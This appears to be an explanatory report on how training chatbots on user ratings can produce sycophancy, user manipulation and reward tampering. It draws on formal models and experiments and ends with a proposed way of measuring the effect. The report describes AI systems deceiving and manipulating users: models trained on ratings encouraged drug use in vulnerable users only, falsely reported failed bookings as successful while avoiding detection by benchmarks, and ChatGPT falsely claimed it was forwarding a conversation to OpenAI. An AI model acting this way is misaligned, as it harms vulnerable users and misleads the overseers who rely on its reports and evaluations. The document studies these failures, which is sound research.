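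The example of Bob, a potential conspiracy theorist, illustrates the difference because the system can change what he rewards. At each step, the system can push conspiracy content or do nothing. While Bob is a non-believer, he gives a reward of −100 for a push and 10 for doing nothing. One push makes him a believer, and he then gives a reward of 100 for each further push.

Suppose the system maximises the total of these rewards over some number of steps, called the horizon, and Bob gives each reward as he is at the time. Over two steps, pushing earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Any horizon above two therefore favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Every reward in this calculation accurately records what Bob thought when he gave it.

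### Which Bob should decide?

The best policy is never to push if we judge by the non-believer's standards, and always to push if we judge by the believer's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a proxy with one true reward, but this case has two candidates for the true reward.

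Using Bob's initial preferences throughout removes the incentive to convert him, but it keeps him a believer if he starts as one. This is the reward lock-in described earlier. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help either, because Bob, still a believer, will again say that he wants the content.

Even a developer who measures rewards accurately can't tell from them alone which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Bob and to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she feels energetic and wants more nudges. Many people would side with the later Diana and with the earlier Bob, the non-believer, although the two problems are mathematically identical.

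Adding up accurate rewards can go wrong even when there is no ambiguity. In another of their examples, a person initially gives the system a reward of 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore earns more by influencing her to give higher rewards, even though in both states she prefers that it do nothing.

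### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a more deliberate form of the problem, in which an agent acts while it is still learning what its goal should be. The paper's example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easy and worth a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and worth 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so a child who knows this can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

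Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. Such an agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, she still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 she would get by asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). They proved that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss if its possible rewards are suitably relabelled.

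A reader's comment on the blog post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example closer to a chatbot's situation. An agent can give someone heroin or ask her first. If it gives her the drug, it will learn from her delight that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, she will refuse, and it will learn that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by both standards, but the agent gives her the heroin because it then receives 5, while asking would earn it only 1.

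An agent can manipulate what it is rewarded for even when it can't shift the average outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn reward if its opponent wins instead. White and black are each still 50% likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change.

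Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. Similarly, a developer could reward a chatbot according to what a user would have thought if she had never talked to it, but would have to estimate this because nobody can observe it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that lets people modify it while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and retraining on users' ratings is such a process.

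Their agent foresees how its actions will change its goal. Biased convergence requires no foresight, because a developer who keeps retraining a chatbot on altered opinions can produce the same result even if the chatbot only tries to please its current user.

### Reward tampering

Reward tampering is a narrower idea than reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three forms from this line of work:

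- Wireheading is rewriting the code of the reward function.
- Feedback tampering is influencing the users who train a reward model.
- Input tampering is manipulating the information that the reward function receives.

The chatbot's goodbyes exploited the reward model without altering it, so they were not tampering. Everitt and colleagues call this "gaming" and exclude it. Changing a user's beliefs to get better ratings would be feedback tampering, and it resembles the user tampering found in simulated recommenders. Everitt and colleagues cite a possible existing case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence people's emotions to get more likes.

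Biased convergence can involve tampering but doesn't have to. The developer who gave up on correcting users after three unlucky trials ended up with the worse policy, although nothing had interfered with the users or the reward.

### A test for telling them apart

A developer can tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the failure remains. One change is to make the reward for every reply equal what the user really thinks of it. The other is to keep the user's beliefs and preferences as they were before she first used the chatbot.

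Perfect measurement would stop the unwanted goodbyes, but keeping the users from changing would not, because they were already leaving hearts at the end of conversations. In the flu-shot example from Hardt's model, by contrast, the false answer wins even though the measurement is already exact. If the users don't change, the feedback strength is zero and the true answer wins, because approval stays at 62% for the true answer and 57% for the false one.

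When a developer has abandoned a good option too early, measuring the replies that the chatbot still gives doesn't help, because those measurements are already right. The developer also has to measure the replies that the chatbot no longer gives. If people preferred agreement to truth before they used the chatbot, none of these changes will fix the failure, because the fault is in the decision to train on approval.

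| Failure | Perfect the measurement of current replies | Also measure untried replies | Freeze the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goodbyes | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Correction abandoned too early | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Users changed by the chatbot | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Users who always preferred agreement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Researchers can make these changes exactly in a simulation. With real people, they can substitute newcomers to the chatbot for frozen users. Perfecting the measurement is closer to existing practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the developer closes the loophole.

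The two failures typically differ in other ways too:

| | Reward hacking | Biased convergence |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The reward overrates replies that do not serve its purpose | The feedback depends on earlier outputs, early luck or a taste for agreement |
| What an auditor would see | High scores for replies that careful judges dislike | High scores and satisfied users, with an error that shows only against outside evidence or the views of people the chatbot has not influenced |
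| Does a better reward model help? | Usually | Not if it only predicts the altered approval more accurately |
| Does restarting from another point change the outcome? | Usually not, because the same flaw is still there to exploit | Yes if there are several resting points, no if there is only one |

### The case for calling it reward hacking

Some researchers would reject the distinction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy, and counts any optimisation that exploits this gap as hacking. The survey includes sycophancy, as well as cases where a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other until they share blind spots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably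 learned to manipulate and deceive, even when few users were susceptible. The paper calls this "feedback gaming". On this view, the user is part of the reward system, and the model exploits her.

For factual questions, this view is largely right, because the developer has a fixed true reward. If training moves a chatbot from mostly accurate answers to popular false ones, the chatbot has hacked its proxy by any of the definitions above. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering as a special case of hacking. They consider the line between tampering and gaming imprecise, because a reward function that accounted for the effects of tampering could penalise it.

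The broad label "reward hacking" doesn't cover every case of biased convergence. If a chatbot agrees with users too often from the start and unlucky trials keep it that way, it has converged on a bad policy without getting worse, which is not reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The label also requires a true reward, which a developer may not have when a chatbot changes someone's values or ambitions. Even where the label fits, it can lead developers to the wrong remedy, because they will probably start by improving the reward model.

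Real systems can combine the two failures. Training on users' heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful and quicker to say goodbye, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Many users may simply have liked the warmer tone. If it also made them more attached to the chatbot, their later hearts would partly reflect that attachment. Comparing the versions in a single round of testing couldn't show whether this happened.

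The "alignment collapse" example, with its warm but inaccurate replies, also only partly resembles reward hacking. The reward model undervalued accuracy, but the feedback was honest and the stopping point depended on where training began.

### Changing the horizon

Bob's case suggests that shortening the planning horizon would be an easy remedy, since a system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert him. Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by identifying three effects of a longer horizon.

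A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten messages to change someone's mind, a system trained on five-message conversations can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to gain reward from influencing the person, as it did with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way for the person to change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run by influencing her than by leaving her alone, influencing her is the best policy for every sufficiently long horizon.

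But a longer horizon can also reveal the drawbacks of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system that counts only the next click will use it, but one that counts a month of clicks may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons against clickbait, but they warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make people addicted.

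A developer may not know what horizon a system has. Suppose a video platform shows whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest session. Each prediction includes everything the user will watch afterwards under the current version of the system, so the system takes later videos into account even though it appears short-sighted because it chooses one at a time. The next version chooses the best video given those predictions, and the developer then measures sessions again and updates the predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy, and that it reaches that policy if the predictions are accurate enough. A chatbot could become far-sighted in the same way if a developer repeatedly retrains it to give the reply most likely to bring a user back next month.

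### Eight objectives and their faults

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should maximise.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before |
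| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Can't help her to do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her natural development unchanged | Often allows almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
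| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |

Ordinary RLHF is closest to the final and myopic objectives, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. It favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one, because a single push makes him a believer, who will then look back and give the conversion 100.

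Even initial reward doesn't always discourage influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write. This will turn him into someone who regrets becoming a poet, and the system will keep encouraging him even then.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and it works well when a person's possible selves agree on something. For example, someone may be unable to decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. That person and both future selves think either career is better than staying undecided, so the system may encourage one. Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the system must leave him alone.

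More recent work accepts that a developer can't avoid this choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that developers should govern it openly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, and points out that personalised assistants also go wrong if they treat a user's current preferences as fixed.

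The choice is easier for factual questions. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of judging each action as the person would if her beliefs were correct, which is a form of privileged reward. The woman with doubts about the flu shot presumably wants to avoid serious illness both before and after the chatbot changes her mind. A developer could therefore use medical evidence, instead of her rating, to judge whether the advice serves that aim.

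## What has been observed in chatbots and the people who use them?

The loop closes outside a simulation only if training on ratings changes the chatbot, the chatbot changes its users, those users then rate replies differently, and the developer trains a later version on the new ratings. Researchers have direct evidence that training on ratings changes chatbots and that chatbots change people, at least for a while. They know much less about how changed users rate replies, and no public study has traced the effect of those ratings on the next model.

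### Training on simulated ratings

The most direct experiment on repeated training with user ratings dates from 2024. Williams and Carroll took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and let it talk to simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. They trained the chatbot towards the replies that users liked most and away from the ones they liked least. Then they let the new version talk to more users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They built four settings:

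- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed with an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then gave better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
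- On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The original model behaved well in most of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, changed in the same way.

Williams and Carroll then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting easy to exploit. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while everyone else rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encourage harm only among the vulnerable users. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because nothing in those tests resembled a vulnerable user.

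Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, although the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings, it more often steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

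The experiment shows that repeated training on exploitable ratings can make a chatbot harmful, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can make ratings more exploitable from one round to the next, because the simulated users' tastes stayed the same. The advice setting comes closest to showing this, since the chatbot's reply affected what the user did, which in turn affected how she rated the rest of the conversation, but Williams and Carroll call that setup unrealistic.

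Studies with real people support parts of the result. Williams and Carroll cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Meta's later experiment with heart reactions, which used feedback from real users, produced milder side effects, such as the unwanted goodbyes.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

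Besides adding the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This is good evidence that approval data can make a real chatbot more sycophantic, but how much the ratings contributed is unknown because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without them.

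OpenAI also explained why its checks missed the problem. Before the release, it ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and a small number of users tried the new model. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage, and the results were positive. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that reward.

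The episode was an incomplete case of biased convergence, because the system never reached a stable state. User feedback was also one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. Many people evidently dislike heavy flattery, at least when it appears suddenly. A similar change spread over several updates might have attracted less attention.

### How agreement changes people's judgement

Myra Cheng and colleagues published the largest experiments on sycophancy and judgement in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

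One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. A typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 statements, so explicit approval made up roughly a tenth of all its replies.

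The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States who were fluent in English. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a single reply. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. To take part, they had to remember a conflict similar to one of four examples, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous and fairly minor.

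The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with people who received disapproving ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
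| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies.

People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply significantly changed their judgement of the quarrel. Participants who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected, and many described a sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

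Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that a chatbot's replies can change a person's judgement within minutes. It is weaker evidence that flattery alone does so, because the study had no neutral chatbot and part of the difference could come from criticism making people less certain. (The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval.) In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more certain may have been right. The study measured what people intended to do that day, not whether they later apologised.

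*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* uses a rule-discovery task with a known answer, so nobody has to judge who was right. An ordinary chatbot made participants more confident but less likely to find the hidden rule. Participants who received unbiased examples found it five times as often. As the mathematical models predicted, a chatbot can increase confidence without bringing anyone closer to the truth. However, a short puzzle involves none of the pride or worry that people bring to their own lives.

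Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

None of these studies tests whether exposure changes how people rate later replies. Participants in the *Science* study rated the chatbot they had just used, so their ratings reflect both the quality of the replies and the effect of having read them. The experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues come closer because they showed preferences and feelings changing with use, but neither group asked people with different histories of chatbot use to rate the same replies.

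### Thousands of messages

Some people talk to a chatbot for far longer than any experiment lasts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Mehta and colleagues' chat logs also came from 19 people, and the two papers share several researchers, so their logs should probably count as one sample.

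Everyone in that sample had been harmed. Some volunteered through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred several more. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, were in other languages or had unreadable formats. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The study can therefore describe what happens in a delusional spiral, but not how often one occurs or whether a different model would have prevented it.

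About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. The sycophancy rate is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes any reply that summarised what the user had said, as a good listener would. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 77.9% of a test sample.

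Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Affection might have kept people talking, but it is equally possible that people who were already absorbed in the conversation were more likely to express affection. Moore and colleagues say their results are correlations and that future studies need to look for causes.

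For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. The episode lasted nearly a month, and OpenAI could have noticed it, because its own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages when applied to the transcript. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

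Reports from users are even less representative. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collects accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing false beliefs, including one from a user whose friend developed spiritual delusions after long conversations. These accounts show what kinds of harm people notice, but people who still believe a delusion are unlikely to complain about it.

According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Anthropic examined one million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and found that sycophancy was most common when people asked for relationship advice. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic did not start from cases of harm, so its sample reflects everyday use better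 than the 19 logs do. However, the findings describe only Claude's replies, not what happened to the users afterwards.

The same article reports an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, in which 36% said that patients had become dependent on a chatbot and 15% said that patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one such patient counts as much as one with ten.

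### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot with memory can carry a user's beliefs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked the models the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, which included details such as age, education and personality, and used another language model to compare the replies. They looked separately at whether a reply was emotionally supportive and whether it gave way on the substance.

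Personalisation generally made the replies more validating and more hedged, but its effect on the substance depended on the chatbot's role. When users asked for personal advice, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In moral judgements, the substance did not change. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. In ten-round debates between two copies of one model, the copy defending a position gave it up significantly more often when the copy attacking it argued from invented personal experience. On factual questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

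These results suggest that a chatbot can know about a user without becoming sycophantic. But the invented user descriptions combined traits at random, whereas a chatbot's memory of a real user might include months of worries about the flu shot. A model could respond quite differently to those worries than to a user's age and education.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested longer histories, using 2,400 scripted sequences of 10 to 50 sessions each. Models that adapted strongly to the user also tended to drift with her opinions. Those that stayed closer to the facts drifted less but often missed cases where new evidence gave her good reason to change her mind. The users were scripted and the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are only a rough guide to current systems.

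A model may also become sycophantic because of what it assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) asked models to state these assumptions. Models that assumed a user wanted emotional support were more likely to give validating replies. Surprisingly, models that assumed a user wanted an objective answer were also more sycophantic.

### What companies changed

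After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could discourage flattery, but it has the drawbacks of any longer time horizon.

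OpenAI later reported that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 (Singh, 2026, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*). Anthropic used its analysis of conversations to improve training. It said that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that Opus 4.8 improved further. Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. The companies' figures are not comparable because each used its own test. Readers also learn little from a halved rate about how sycophantic a model still is unless the company gives the original rate.

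Outside researchers have found large differences between models. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put models through simulated 12-step conversations and found that they generally tended to perpetuate delusions. In a test from April 2026, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London created a simulated user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn but had no history of psychosis. Lee began by wondering whether the world was a simulation and gradually became convinced that it was. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had high-risk profiles. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better. Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* adds that the safer models became more cautious as the conversation grew longer.

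*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar divide. In delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies from open models also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% of those from two proprietary models.

The same study suggests that banning all agreement would be a mistake. With delusional users, models that had accepted what the user said for several turns in a row took fewer protective steps than models that had not. With users who were distressed but not delusional, they took slightly more.

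Instructions can also help. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic reduced the rate at which correct answers became wrong ones by up to 6.5 percentage points. In some cases, though, the models replaced correct answers with expressions of uncertainty. A user who wrongly believed the flu shot was dangerous, for example, would then be told that the answer was uncertain.

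The tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy and that some have done so, but they don't show that the pressure towards it has gone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the *Science* study by pointing to their recent work on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since users prefer the behaviour that causes it. They recommend that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model's release.

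### Illness, choice and coincidence

Some people who become delusional while using a chatbot would have become delusional anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, there would be 50,000 cases a year among those users, many of them with long chat histories. A collection of such histories therefore can't show that chatbots raised the number of cases.

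Illness may also cause the heavy use. A person in the early stages of psychosis might withdraw from friends and start talking to a chatbot at night, which would make the long conversations a symptom. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites clinical research on how vulnerable people are at this stage. Many researchers doubt that AI can cause delusions in people who were not already vulnerable, according to Slashdot, and the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin prefers the neutral term "AI-associated delusions".

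On the other side, United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* mentions a woman in San Francisco who needed hospital treatment despite having no history of psychosis. One case can't settle the question, because every psychotic illness has a first episode. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but the review did not compare them with similar patients who did not use one.

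But prior illness does not explain everything. Lee sent the same kinds of messages to all five chatbots, so differences in the user can't explain the differences in their replies. A vulnerable person could plausibly do better with a chatbot that questions a delusion than with one that elaborates on it, even if neither would have caused the illness. In the *Science* study, random assignment ruled out prior differences between participants as the main explanation, and the effects persisted after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. But evidence that people become surer of their side in a quarrel is not evidence that they become delusional.

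Self-selection could also explain changes in ratings. People who like agreement may keep using an agreeable chatbot while others leave. If half of 100 users prefer agreement and 20 of the others leave, the share who prefer agreement rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. This would still be a feedback loop, because the chatbot's earlier replies determined who stayed to rate the later ones. But it would need a different remedy, because the developer would have to hear from the people who left.

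### Has anyone observed the full loop?

No public study has shown the full loop, in which a chatbot changes its users, their changed ratings train a new model, and that model influences them again. The analysis of WildChat could not establish whether the new versions had learned from the users it studied. The GPT-4o update may have come closest to this loop, because OpenAI trained it on ratings from people who were already using ChatGPT. But the company's accounts don't say whether using ChatGPT had changed what those people approved of.

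A developer could look for the missing evidence in its own records. It would need to know:

- when each user gave a rating, which version of the model the user was rating, and how long the user had been using the chatbot
- which ratings went into the training of each later version
- how newcomers and long-term users rate the same replies
- how users' beliefs changed over time, from surveys that they had agreed to answer
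- how each version answers a fixed set of questions with known answers

Records alone could not rule out self-selection, because long-term users are the people who chose to stay. The developer could test for it by randomly assigning new users to a more or less agreeable version for a month, then asking all of them, including those who had stopped using it, to rate the same replies. It could then train one copy of the model on each group's ratings and compare the copies.

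Even a small difference in ratings could matter. Suppose people who used the less agreeable version prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60% of the time, and people who used the more agreeable version do so 65% of the time. By the formula from the analysis of RLHF, with an optimisation pressure of 2, one round of training on the first group's ratings would raise a chatbot's rate of agreement with false claims from 40% to 60%. Training on the second group's ratings would raise it to 70%. The ten-point gap would be the part of the new model's sycophancy that the old model caused by changing its users, and the developer could measure it without releasing either version.
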